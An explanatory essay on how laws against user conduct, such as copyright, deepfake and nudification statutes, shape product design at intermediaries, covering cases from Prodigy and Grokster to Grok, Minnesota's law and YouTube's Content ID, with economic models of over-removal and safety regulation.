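# How laws aimed at end-user conduct reshape technology design

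## How a rule about users reaches the maker of a product

A conduct law forbids or penalises something an end user does, such as copying a film, sending spam or sharing an intimate picture of someone without their consent. Many such laws contain no rules about product design, but companies often change their products anyway because they can face lawsuits, lose a legal immunity or lose a business partner over what their users do. The effect goes back at least to the online message boards of the early 1990s, and it now extends to AI models that can turn an ordinary photograph into a convincing nude.

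The Take It Down Act, a US federal law that President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to post explicit imagery of people without their consent, including AI-made forgeries. In April 2026 James Strahler, a 37-year-old Ohio man, became the first person convicted under it, according to Radio Big Boy's *Ohio Man Is 1st Person Convicted Under Law Criminalizing Intimate Deepfakes* (2026). The US Department of Justice said Strahler sent at least six women harassing messages with nude images of them, some real and some AI-generated. He used more than 100 AI models, according to Rep. Salazar's office (*Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026).

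In January 2026, eight months after the Act was signed, the social media platform X announced a change to Grok, the chatbot and image generator made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On X, Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in bikinis or other revealing clothing. DW reported that the restriction applied to all users, including paying ones. The prosecution dealt with one offender, while the product change also affected people with a lawful reason for the edit, such as a swimwear seller with a consenting model. It is hard to establish from the timing alone whether the Act influenced the change.

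### Why lawmakers turn to firms

Users are numerous and often anonymous, and many could not pay damages if they lost a lawsuit. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, describes one attempt to enforce copyright against them, the No Electronic Theft Act of 1997. Large-scale copying once took money and equipment, so the main offenders were businesses. The internet let ordinary people do the same damage through small favours to friends and strangers. Congress responded by allowing criminal prosecution of people who shared copyrighted works for no profit. Without more money for enforcement, though, copying did not return to its earlier level. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the US Supreme Court similarly said of music that suing each infringer "does little to stem the tide".

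An intermediary is a firm whose product or service stands between users and the forbidden act, such as a host, a mail provider or a card network. Intermediaries are few and easy to locate, they have assets, and one change to their systems affects every user at once. In 1986 the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out when it makes sense to require such a gatekeeper to prevent misconduct. The misconduct should be serious and of a kind that practicable penalties can't deter, and private incentives to stop it should be missing or weak. The gatekeeper must be able to detect it at reasonable cost and prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has. Kraakman also considered the costs to innocent third parties.

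Kraakman was writing about lawyers and accountants, who know their clients well. Online, reliable prevention is often the hardest requirement to meet, because a user turned away by one service can try another. Displacement is this movement of users to tools or places the law does not reach.

About a decade later Lawrence Lessig, another legal scholar, argued that regulators could also regulate the technology itself, because how software is built determines what people can do with it. Zittrain found that American courts and legislators had made little use of that power by 2006. They added duties mainly where a firm was already monitoring its users for its own reasons. "Law followed code and code followed business model", Zittrain wrote of the early defamation cases. Influence therefore does not always run from the statute to the product.

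### Four routes from law to design

Pressure over users' conduct affects a product's design in four ways: the maker can be liable for what users do, it can have immunity only if it meets certain conditions, the law can set requirements for the product itself, and business partners can make demands.

Liability for users' acts is called secondary liability, which means legal responsibility for another person's wrong because one helped, encouraged or profited from it. US copyright law has three forms. Vicarious liability applies to a firm that profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if it knows nothing of the particular act. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) gives the example of a venue owner who is liable for infringing performances on the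 premises. Contributory liability depends on the firm's own role in the infringement, and lower courts long found it where a firm knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. Inducement means actively encouraging infringement, for instance by advertising a product as a tool for piracy.

The Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability for copyright infringement in *Cox* in March 2026. Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, had received 163,148 notices of infringement in roughly two years. Sony said Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringing in that time. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, but the Court threw out the finding of contributory liability. A copyright owner must now prove intent, and can do so only by showing that the provider induced infringement or that its service was tailored to infringement, with no substantial lawful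 use. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to win cases against AI companies whose users generate infringing material.

A test of intent may change a firm's advertising more than its code. Grokster, a file-sharing company, lost in the Supreme Court in 2005 because it had courted users of Napster, an earlier service known for pirated music. The Court treated the lack of a filter as supporting evidence of intent, but not enough on its own. Zittrain concluded that software makers would learn to stop promoting illegal uses, while their tools would stay much the same. Grokster closed, but copies of its program already on people's computers kept working.

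When a firm can be held liable for what its users do, the effect on design depends on what it must do to avoid liability. A firm with a duty to act on notice can wait for a complaint and then remove the material. A duty to monitor means looking for the material before anyone complains, which at any significant scale requires building detection into the product. Two defamation cases show the difference. In 1991 a court compared the online service CompuServe to a bookseller, liable only if it knew or had reason to know what it was carrying. In 1995 another court compared Prodigy, which screened its message boards to keep them family-friendly, to a newspaper publisher, responsible for everything it let through. Defamation law, which limits what users may say about each other, thus gave Prodigy a reason to remove its filter, and the court accepted that the firm might respond by becoming more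 passive.

The weakness of notice is that a host that wants to stay out of court tends to believe the complainant and block lawful material to protect itself, a problem called over-removal. When internal emails about flaws in Diebold's voting machines leaked, the company sent copyright notices to the services hosting the emails, and Swarthmore College made its students take them down. The students sued, and Diebold paid $125,000 for knowingly misrepresenting its claim, but only after the emails had been removed.

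Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which no provider of an online service may be "treated as the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another". A host can therefore edit, delete or leave alone what its users post without being liable as a publisher. Congress wanted to encourage voluntary screening, so it removed the liability that came with it. In early cases, courts read the rule broadly enough to protect a host that did nothing after a complaint. Section 230 does not cover copyright or federal crimes. It also applies only to information that comes from somebody else, as a federal appeals court remarked in 2003, so a company whose own model generated an image has a weaker claim to protection.

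A safe harbor is immunity that a firm keeps only while it meets stated conditions. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 offers one to hosts that, among other things, remove material on notice and have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Section 230's basic rule sets no comparable conditions, so a firm is free to screen material but has little reason to. A safe harbor gives the firm a reason, but only as long as it fears being held liable without the protection. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result in *Cox* but not the reasoning, objected that internet providers no longer face a realistic threat of liability and so have no use for the safe harbor. Cox's own lawyer conceded this at the hearing. The majority answered that the 1998 Act had only created defences and never imposed liability.

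Minnesota put the duty directly on companies. Its May 2026 law concerns nudification, the use of software to make a clothed person in a picture appear undressed. According to The Jakarta Post's *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), the law prohibits website operators, software developers and others from allowing users to create realistic images of an intimate body part that the original photo did not show. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports fines of up to $500,000 per violation. Strictly speaking, this is not a law about user conduct, because the company has the duty whether or not anyone pursues the user.

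When a statute places a duty directly on developers, its wording becomes something like a specification. Mike Masnick (2026), writing on the blog Techdirt, objects that Minnesota's definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh and that the ban has no exception for consent. A developer who took the text literally might have to refuse many harmless edits.

Business partners can require a maker to change its product even when no statute does. A card network, an app store or an investor can make the change a condition of the relationship, usually because it fears for its own legal position or reputation. This pressure is hard to study because the terms are often private and no judge has to explain them.

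### Who can still change the product

Each of these routes works better when the maker still controls the product. Once a video recorder left the factory, its maker could no longer change it. Zittrain foresaw that if software stayed connected to its maker, the maker could alter it at any time, including on a regulator's orders.

A hosted AI model, which users reach only through its operator's app or interface, fits that description. The operator can add a filter overnight, for everybody or for one state. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. The developer can choose the training data and build in safeguards before release, but cannot recall the copies afterwards, and other people can alter them by fine-tuning, which is further training for a narrower purpose. In this respect an open-weight model is more like Grokster's program than like Grok.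 Lawmakers can still reach the websites that distribute such models, since those sites are intermediaries. But Strahler had more than 100 models to choose from, and a user with that many loses little when one starts refusing requests.

### Telling whether a law caused a design

Companies also change products because of scandal, cost or a competitor's move, so a change that follows a law may have happened entirely for other reasons. Timing, geography, comparison with companies not subject to the law, and the company's own documents help show whether the law contributed.

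Timing is the easiest evidence to check, but also the easiest to misread. X restricted Grok eight months after the Take It Down Act became law, but much sooner after a scandal. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes a report that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images within 11 days of the launch of a new editing feature. PBS reported that Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and that California announced an investigation on the day of X's statement. On dates alone, the outcry and the threat of official action explain the change better than the federal Act does. However, firms may act before a law takes effect, so an early change does not rule out the law's influence.

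X's statement contained two measures, only one of which stopped at the law's borders. X blocked editing real people into revealing clothing everywhere. It blocked generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", and TechSpot named the UK as one of them. The second measure is hard to explain without the law.

Minnesota is a narrower case. xAI said that it had disabled nudification for users in the state and that moderation of their image-editing prompts had risen by more than 10%, according to eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. The company's usage rules already prohibited nudifying real people, in Minnesota and elsewhere, so the state law appears to have changed the software's behavior when the written policy had not. A federal appeals court blocked the law in early October 2026, which allows a further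 test. If xAI added the restrictions for fear of fines, it now has less reason to keep them. The cause of a worldwide change is harder to identify, because a firm may obey one country's law everywhere to avoid running several versions of its product.

The ideal comparison is a similar firm outside the law's reach, but one seldom exists, so openly shared models are the usual substitute. A European watchdog tested nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, and seven of them undressed a woman when plainly asked (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). The law could explain the gap between those tools and Grok, but many such tools also have no operator to run a filter. Another approach is to compare how a single product handles requests the law covers and requests it doesn't. *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs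 When Asked* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that in tests by The Guardian, chatbots refused some requests to remove a woman's dress but removed religious head coverings. The refusals roughly matched the scope of laws on intimate images, which generally concern nudity, although developers might have drawn the same line without those laws.

A firm's own documents can show a motive that the other signs only suggest. xAI told the Minnesota court that it would suspend features for users in the state because it was concerned about fines. That is a direct statement of motive, but xAI was suing to overturn the law at the time and so had an interest in making the burden look heavy. Documents written for another purpose are better evidence. A brief by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) cites a WIRED report that SpaceX listed Grok's "Spicy" mode as a risk in its IPO filing, where understating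 a legal risk can itself be costly.

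## What economic theory predicts

Knowing beforehand what design change to expect from a law makes it easier to tell whether the law caused a change. Economists and legal scholars have worked on such predictions since the 1980s by asking when one party should pay for harm another causes, and how a firm behaves once it has to pay.

### Gatekeepers

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) used the term gatekeeper liability for the liability of private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. For example, an accountant can stop a fraud unknown to the police by refusing to sign false accounts. The wrongdoer remains liable, and the gatekeeper serves as an additional "cop on the beat".

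Kraakman's condition that gatekeepers reliably prevent misconduct is easier to meet in finance than online. A company that loses its auditor has to find another in a small, licensed profession, but a user can switch websites within a minute.

Kraakman also distinguished several roles, which Zittrain applied to online services. A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing to the authorities. A bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test, while a chaperone watches over a continuing relationship and makes finer judgments. In software, these roles might become a reporting channel, an account ban, and a system that examines everything a user does. A lawyer or accountant can act as a chaperone, but to do the same, the operator of a message board would have to judge whether strangers' statements about each other were true, which Zittrain thought "no easy task". Removing whatever a complainant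 points to is much cheaper and closer to a bouncer's job.

Gatekeeper liability has known weaknesses even in finance. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, notes that gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing, and that they depend on income from the clients they are supposed to watch. Large transactions also involve several gatekeepers, which complicates their incentives. Similarly, a sexual deepfake may involve a model developer, an app maker, an app store and a hosting company, each with some reason to leave the checking to the others.

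Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, adds an objection specific to the internet, that Kraakman's approach treats the people subject to a gatekeeper's control as possible wrongdoers and gives little weight to their rights, such as free expression and privacy. An overly strict auditor mostly inconveniences a client, but an overcautious search engine or host can keep lawful speech from the public.

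### The cheapest preventer

The economic case for indirect liability is that the party able to prevent a harm most cheaply should bear its cost. William Landes and Richard Posner developed this kind of reasoning in their economic analysis of accident law. Lichtman and Eric Posner, Richard's son, applied it to the internet in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2004), questioning why internet providers should be largely immune when worms and viruses spread through their networks. In a shorter version of the argument, Lichtman (2004) noted that indirect liability is common offline. For example, a bar sometimes has to pay when a customer it served hurts someone while driving drunk.

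Suppose an infected computer will do $500 of damage to strangers, nobody can find its owner, and its internet provider could disconnect it for $5. If the provider has to pay for the damage, it will spend the $5. If disconnection would cost $600, it will pay the damages instead, which is also the cheaper outcome for society. Liability gives the provider a reason to find the best design itself, whereas a statute that prescribes a particular safeguard relies on the regulator to know which design is best.

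The argument depends on the firm weighing all the costs and benefits, and online intermediaries often don't. Hamdani observed in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* that a provider does not capture the full value of the activity it polices, so strict liability would make it too cautious. Zittrain similarly argued that a single programmer could end up bearing the risk of an entire industry's piracy, whereas a manufacturer of physical goods can spread the cost of many small injuries over all the units it sells.

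### Why a host removes too much

In 1959 the US Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made booksellers liable for obscene books whether or not they knew the contents. The Court reasoned that such a bookseller would stock only what he had inspected, and "the bookseller's burden would become the public's burden". Jack Balkin later analysed this effect as collateral censorship. Seth Kreimer, who called it proxy censorship, wrote that intermediaries have "a peculiarly fragile commitment to the speech that they facilitate".

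Liability for speech makes both speakers and hosts cautious, but a host would suppress more than the speaker would. Felix Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, attributes the difference to both benefits and risks. People post to build a reputation, warn others, take revenge or express themselves, and the host gets none of these benefits. It may earn advertising revenue, but hardly any of it depends on a single post. The speaker also knows the facts better, while the host has to assess a large volume of material quickly. A true report of corporate wrongdoing can be among the most valuable posts and also among the riskiest to host.

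For example, an item might earn its host $0.10 and be worth a further $5 to users. If it is unlawful, it does $1,000 of harm, which the host must pay for. The host loses money on the item once the chance of illegality passes $0.10 divided by $1,000, or 1 in 10,000. When users' benefit is also counted, removal is worthwhile only above $5.10 divided by $1,000, or 51 in 10,000. The host therefore over-removes items whose chance of illegality lies between those two figures.

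If a host carries 10,000 items that each have a 0.2% chance of being unlawful, about 20 of them will be unlawful. Those 20 do $20,000 of harm in total, while the whole group provides $51,000 of benefit, so society is better off keeping every item if nobody can tell which ones are unlawful. But a host liable for that harm would earn $1,000 from the items and owe $20,000, so it would remove all of them, including about 9,980 lawful ones.

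The same figures suggest that the host will spend too little on accuracy. If a reviewer could determine whether one of these items was lawful, the answer would be worth almost $2 to society, because it would avoid an expected $2 of harm while preserving nearly all the benefit. The answer would be worth less than ten cents to the host, which would gain only the revenue from an item it would otherwise delete. A crude filter that blocks anything doubtful is therefore the more profitable design.

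However, the example assumes that the host always pays for unlawful items. If only 1 in 100 led to a successful claim, the host's expected bill for an unlawful item would be $10, and it would keep anything with less than a 1 in 100 chance of being illegal, which is too lenient. With these numbers, the host makes the socially correct choice if it pays for about 2% of unlawful items. It removes too much if the rate is higher and too little if it is lower. High penalties also lead to more removal. At Minnesota's maximum fine of $500,000 per violation, and with certain enforcement, a host earning ten cents from an item would remove it if the chance of illegality exceeded 1 in 5 million.

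A legislature could in principle reduce the damages until the host's threshold was right, to about $19.60 in this case, but it would need to know what each kind of item is worth, and victims would recover very little. Felix Wu concludes that immunity makes sense where the law holds hosts to a rule written for speakers. Where lawmakers design the liability for the intermediary, they can take its incentives into account, and an objection has to address the rule they wrote. By that reasoning, the dispute over Minnesota's nudification law should focus on its definitions and fines, because the law places the duty directly on the company.

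Some scholars think market pressure or the benefits of liability fully answer the objection. A host that deletes too much will lose customers and attract bad publicity, and some excess deletion may be justified if it protects people from serious abuse. Felix Wu replies to the market argument that users often lack a meaningful choice of service or do not know what a host has removed. The argument about benefits is harder to dismiss because its strength depends on the harm. The $1,000 in the example might be far too high for a copied song and far too low for an intimate image.

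### How a conditional safe harbor changes the sum

If the same host has immunity on the condition that it removes an item when somebody complains, its expected liability before a complaint is zero. It therefore keeps everything, even an item with a 10% chance of being unlawful, which does $100 of expected harm for $5.10 of benefit. After a complaint, the host faces the original trade-off again, earning ten cents if it keeps the item but losing $1,000 if the complaint is right. It will remove the item unless it is more than 99.99% sure that the complaint is wrong, and finding out would usually cost more than ten cents.

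Suppose that, among the 10,000 items above, the victims of all 20 unlawful items complain and 10 other people complain about lawful ones. The host removes 30 items, a third of them lawful, whereas under full liability it would have removed all 10,000. But the 20 unlawful items stay up until their victims find them, which is a serious drawback if most of the harm happens in the first few hours. The host's investment should go into complaint forms and removal queues, since looking for unlawful items earns it nothing.

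As the Diebold case showed, this arrangement gives complainants considerable power. Felix Wu cites a count in which more than 30% of copyright notices raised substantive legal questions. In *Jawboning in Plain Sight*, Gellis (2024) argues that the conditional protection in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act amounts to unconstitutional government pressure on hosts to remove their users' speech. The pressure is strongest where one failure puts more than one item at risk, as when a host without a policy for cutting off repeat infringers can lose the Act's protection for everything it stores.

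The calculation also depends on what the host would owe without the safe harbor. If it would owe nothing, as Justice Sotomayor feared was the case for internet providers after *Cox*, a complaint no longer changes the calculation.

### Designing around a law

So far the firm has chosen only between obeying and paying. *When Code Isn't Law* (Wu 2003) describes another response. People who dislike a law can lobby to change it, or they can rearrange what they do so that it no longer applies to them, for example by writing software. Wu compared the programmer to a tax lawyer, who looks for gaps between what a law is meant to achieve and what it covers. Some activists were open about this. *On Compliance & Code* (Wu 2003) quotes one observer who advised, after the Supreme Court upheld longer copyright terms in 2003, that "tech people are probably better off spending their energy writing code" than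 taking part in politics.

Firms can often avoid liability because it usually depends on some fact about them that they can change. If liability depends on what a host knows, the host can stop checking what it hosts. If it depends on control, a developer can distribute a program that runs without a central server, as some makers of file-sharing software did. If regulators rely on a developer's continuing connection to its software, as Zittrain foresaw they would, the developer can leave out automatic updates. Releasing an AI model's weights similarly reduces the developer's control over the model, whatever the developer's reasons.

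The court in the Prodigy case treated screening as a commercial choice, worth keeping only if customers would pay enough extra to cover the cost of insuring against what it missed. A firm should choose avoidance when it costs less than compliance, but for Prodigy avoidance would have meant losing its reputation as a family service. Strict liability takes away the advantage of not knowing what users post, but brings back the incentive to remove too much content.

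Not every developer can respond in the same way. Zittrain worried that a broad rule against encouraging infringement would leave the software industry without "a middle class". Large companies can negotiate with rights holders or afford lawsuits, and anonymous programmers can ignore the law. Developers who want to obey the law but can't afford a dispute would drop out. His example was LOCKSS, a system that lets libraries preserve documents by keeping many copies. It relies on the same kind of peer-to-peer network as file-sharing programs, and its academic sponsors would not risk a finding that they had intentionally helped infringers.

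### When the law regulates the wrong firm

Often one firm trains a general AI model and another adapts it for a particular use, so a law aimed at the use may affect only the second firm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this situation mathematically and finds that such a law can make the final product less safe.

The players are a regulator, a "generalist" firm that creates the technology and a "specialist" firm that adapts it. The regulator first sets a minimum safety level for one or both firms. The firms then bargain over how to share the revenue. The generalist brings the technology to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further. If either firm withdraws, both get nothing. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is proportional to the square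 of the safety it adds, so each additional unit of safety costs more than the last.

If the revenue and cost coefficients are all 1 and the firms split the revenue equally, each firm's profit is half the final safety level minus the square of its own contribution. Without regulation, each firm contributes 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.50 and each firm earns 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist alone to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly less than the firms were already achieving. If the generalist contributes nothing, the specialist still prefers meeting the requirement to withdrawing, although its profit is only 0.0049. The generalist would then have no costs and earn 0.245, more than before, so it stops investing in safety and the product ends up at 0.49. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety in this way, and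 a floor of 0.38 would cut it by almost a quarter. The generalist ignores a lower floor, and a floor of 0.50 or more cannot reduce safety below its original level.

In the paper's own version of the example, the firms renegotiate the split once they know the rule. The generalist ends up with about 88% of the revenue, the specialist breaks even, and safety is again 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split that gives both firms a share, some floor on the specialist, set below the unregulated level, will backfire. The range of harmful floors is wider when the generalist receives more of the revenue.

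Floors on both firms can raise both safety and profits. With a minimum of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles to 1 and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. A promise between the firms would not achieve this, because once the generalist had spent its money, the specialist would earn more by investing less. Regulation makes the commitment binding, which may explain why some companies ask to be regulated.

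Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 games in which firms invest in both performance and safety. Regulation again backfired when the safety floor was just below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist. In related games where only the specialist was regulated, the generalist invested only in performance and left safety to the specialist.

The results are not a forecast for deepfake law, because the model assumes that customers pay more for a safer product and that firms always comply, whereas a nudification app earns money from the misuse itself. The model also offers little insight into openly released AI models. It predicts that a generalist with no share of the specialist's revenue invests nothing in safety even without regulation, so regulation cannot reduce its investment. Real developers of open AI models sometimes add safeguards, so they must have motives that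 the equations leave out.

### What the theory predicts for real products

Economic theory predicts that a firm will change its design when it faces a real prospect of paying, still controls the product, and finds the change cheaper than paying or avoiding the law. Heavier penalties for users should have little effect on design if firms face no consequences of their own. Theory also predicts that firms will mainly improve complaint handling if they become liable only after a complaint, but will build detection into the product if they become liable as soon as a user commits the act. If a court removes the liability, expensive safeguards should disappear, though a filter that costs little to run may stay. A rule that applies only to companies that adapt a model should make its original developer less careful, provided the developer shares in their revenue.

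Theory predicts the most overblocking where a single item or request earns the firm almost nothing and lawful cases look much like unlawful ones. An image generator with a flat monthly fee, for example, loses little by refusing one prompt. An auction site earns a commission on each sale, so it should be slower to block. Where successful claims are rare, theory predicts that firms will leave too much unlawful material in place.

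Economic theory predicts that users will move to a substitute when it is free, easy to use and has no operator to hold responsible. Services run by firms with assets to lose should then become stricter while the same requests continue elsewhere, and small law-abiding developers should leave the market before the largest companies or anonymous developers do. If firms with no legal exposure changed their products as much as exposed firms did, that would be evidence against the theory. A large fall in total misuse despite free substitutes would also be hard to reconcile with the theory, because it would suggest that many users give up after the first refusal.

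## Copyright law, file sharing and YouTube's Content ID

Copyright litigation provides a long record for testing these predictions. Rights holders have sued the makers of copying technology since the 1970s, and the lawsuits have forced companies to disclose emails in which they discussed what to build.

### From the video recorder to file sharing

Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder, arguing that Sony was responsible for what its customers copied. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony in 1984, by five votes to four, so Sony did not have to change the recorder. The Court held that recording a broadcast to watch later was fair use, a use of a copyrighted work that needs no permission. It also held that a company may sell copying equipment capable of substantial lawful uses, even if some buyers will infringe.

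Napster, a music-sharing service that started in 1999, stayed in contact with its users through a central index on its servers, which showed who was offering which song. The songs themselves remained on users' computers. In 2001 a federal appeals court found that Napster was probably liable. The Betamax ruling did not protect the company because it knew of specific infringing files and could have deleted them from the index or blocked the people offering them. Napster tried to block songs by name, but users evaded the filter by misspelling the names, and the service went offline that July.

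Later developers built software without the index. Grokster and StreamCast, the maker of a program called Morpheus, distributed software that let users' computers search one another. Neither company could see or block a particular copy, and two lower courts ruled in their favor for that reason in 2003 and 2004. Economic theory predicts this kind of avoidance, but it failed for Aimster, which encrypted its users' exchanges so that it could not tell what they were copying. In 2003 an appeals court in Chicago treated that deliberate ignorance as knowledge of the infringement.

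The Supreme Court closed this gap in *Grokster* (2005) by holding companies liable for inducing infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* explains that a company is liable for its users' infringement if its words or actions show that it supplied the product to encourage that infringement. Removing the index was no defense. StreamCast lost on the same ground in 2006, as did LimeWire, another file-sharing company, in 2010.

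Zittrain expected developers to change their marketing in response, and YouTube's early emails give that some support. In September 2005, three months after the ruling, co-founder Chad Hurley told colleagues that "we should never promote piracy or tell [users] how to do it". The email appears in YouTube's 2010 court filing, *Defendants’ Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motions for Partial Summary Judgment*, but Hurley wrote it 18 months before the lawsuit began.

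Copyright law shaped the architecture of Cablevision's network video recorder. The cable company designed it to keep a separate copy of a show for every customer who recorded it, so that the customer would legally be the one copying. Cablevision won in court in 2008, and economists later studied the ruling's effect on investment.

YouTube stored its users' videos on its own servers, which gave it more control than Napster had. That control would have made the design legally risky under the reasoning of the Napster case, but the design was viable because Congress had created a safe harbor for hosts seven years before YouTube started.

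### What section 512 requires

Section 512 of the Copyright Act, which Congress added through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), protects four activities: carrying data, caching it temporarily, hosting users' material and linking to material elsewhere. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* sets two conditions for all four. The provider must adopt, announce and reasonably carry out a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". It must also accommodate "standard technical measures" for identifying or protecting works, but a measure qualifies only if copyright owners and service providers have broadly agreed on it.

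A host has to meet further conditions. It must designate an agent to receive complaints. If it learns that particular material is infringing, or learns of facts that make this apparent, it must remove the material quickly. It also must not receive a direct financial benefit from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

The procedure usually begins with a notice from the copyright owner. The notice must identify the work and the infringing copy, give the host enough information to find the copy, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized. The sender risks a perjury charge only for falsely claiming to act for the owner. The host must then remove the material "expeditiously" and promptly tell the user.

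A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice. The counter-notice must include the user's name, address and telephone number, consent to be sued in federal court, and a statement under penalty of perjury that the user believes in good faith the removal was an error. The host then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant goes to court first.

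Few people use the counter-notice procedure. *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* (Sag, 2017) points out that a host that ignores a counter-notice loses only its immunity from a lawsuit by the user, and its terms of service usually rule out such a lawsuit anyway. In 2008, John McCain's presidential campaign lost access to several of its YouTube advertisements for ten days over doubtful copyright claims. In 2013, a record company had a lecture by Lawrence Lessig removed because it included short clips of people dancing to a song. Lessig sent a counter-notice but withdrew it when the company threatened to sue. He later sued the company with free legal help, and it conceded that his use was lawful. Sag considers the case instructive mainly because it was so unusual.

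Section 512 also states that protection does not depend on a provider "monitoring its service or affirmatively seeking facts indicating infringing activity". YouTube therefore designed its early system mainly to handle complaints. According to the company's 2010 filing, it built tools for sending notices and closed the accounts of users who received several copyright strikes. It went slightly further by limiting most uploads to ten minutes, which kept out full-length films, and by blocking files identical to those it had already removed.

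The law also gave YouTube a reason to avoid learning which videos infringed copyright. The site originally let viewers flag videos as copyrighted. In September 2005 Hurley asked his co-founders to remove the option, because a flag might count as notice and make the company liable. Without it, he wrote, the copyright holder would be responsible for complaining. Viacom (2010) presented the email as evidence of bad intent. YouTube told the court that flagging had not worked well, but Viacom replied that this reason appeared in no document from the time. Because Hurley was writing to colleagues, the email is good evidence that the notice rule led YouTube to remove a tool for detecting infringement.

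### Viacom v. YouTube

Viacom, whose businesses included MTV, Comedy Central and Paramount, sued YouTube and its new owner, Google, for $1 billion in March 2007. England's Premier League and other rights holders brought a parallel case. The two cases involved about 79,000 clips, according to *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York.

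The main dispute was over how much a host had to know before it lost the safe harbor. Viacom cited surveys in which YouTube employees estimated that 75–80% of all streams contained copyrighted material. The Second Circuit held that such general awareness was not enough. The safe harbor requires a host to remove infringing material once it knows about it, and a host can only remove items it can identify, so only knowledge of specific items counts. The same applies to "red flag" knowledge, where the host is aware of facts that would make a specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person.

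The court also rejected some of YouTube's arguments. It held that a host can be treated as knowing about a particular infringement if it strongly suspects it and deliberately avoids confirming it. A host can also have the right and ability to control infringement without knowing about each item. But control must mean more than the ability to delete videos, because every host needs that ability to qualify for the safe harbor.

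Emails about individual clips were therefore more dangerous to YouTube than the surveys. In August 2005, co-founder Steve Chen wanted to leave up a CNN clip of the space shuttle until CNN's lawyers complained. Another co-founder, Jawed Karim, agreed that they could remove it "once we're bigger and better known". The Second Circuit sent the case back to the trial court to determine whether YouTube had known about any of the clips in the lawsuit. In April 2013, the trial court found that YouTube had not known about them, had not been willfully blind and lacked sufficient control, according to Midpage's *Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube*. The parties settled the following year.

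None of these decisions required a host to use a filter. The plaintiffs led by the Premier League had objected that YouTube reserved its identification tools for chosen partners, but the Second Circuit ruled that a host could restrict access to such tools without losing its safe harbor protection. The same court upheld another video site's safe harbor in *Capitol Records v. Vimeo* in 2025. Yet YouTube had launched a filter, Content ID, in October 2007, more than five years before it finally won its case.

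### How Content ID works

Searching by title was an unreliable way to find a show's clips on YouTube. In January 2007 BayTSP, a company that Viacom had hired to find its clips, searched the site for "Colbert" and found 400 videos, of which 44 contained material from *The Colbert Report*. A search for clips from *The Daily Show* returned 346 videos, of which one contained material from the show. A filter based on such searches would have blocked commentary, parodies and unrelated videos.

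YouTube's existing block on identical files missed videos that someone had trimmed or recompressed, because it relied on a hash, a short code computed from a file, and those edits change the hash. Content ID uses fingerprint matching, which compares a file with a database of known files using a compact code that still matches after small changes.

A copyright owner first supplies a reference file, such as a song or a television episode. Software computes a fingerprint from its sound or pictures and stores it. When a user uploads a video, the system fingerprints that too and looks for stretches that match a reference, so it can find a few minutes of an episode inside a longer video. It also compares new references with videos already on the site.

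Content ID can recognize a work only if someone has supplied a reference for it. Viacom signed up in February 2008 but, according to YouTube, did not start providing fingerprints until May. A reference containing somebody else's material would produce false claims against other people. YouTube said that in a single month Viacom had demanded the removal of tens of thousands of music videos it did not own, on the basis of an MTV logo. YouTube therefore declined to turn every removed video into a reference automatically, and required owners to warrant that they owned the whole file.

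The copyright owner decides in advance what happens when Content ID finds a match. The owner can block the video, track its audience, or let it stay up with advertising and collect a share of the revenue, and can choose differently for different countries. Viacom's contract specified that Viacom would only block or track.

An uploader can dispute a Content ID claim, and the claimant then has 30 days to release or uphold it. If the claimant upholds it, the uploader can appeal, which gives the claimant seven days to release the claim or send a formal removal notice under the DMCA. Until the claimant sends that notice, it judges objections to its own claim under YouTube's rules, and the uploader cannot use the statutory counter-notice.

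A Content ID match shows that two recordings are the same, but not whether the use is lawful. Sag thinks software could help with clear cases. For example, fifteen minutes of a film in its original order is probably just an abridgement, while the same footage rearranged and mixed with other material is more likely to be a review. Uploaders dispute only a small fraction of claims, but that alone is weak evidence of how many are correct.

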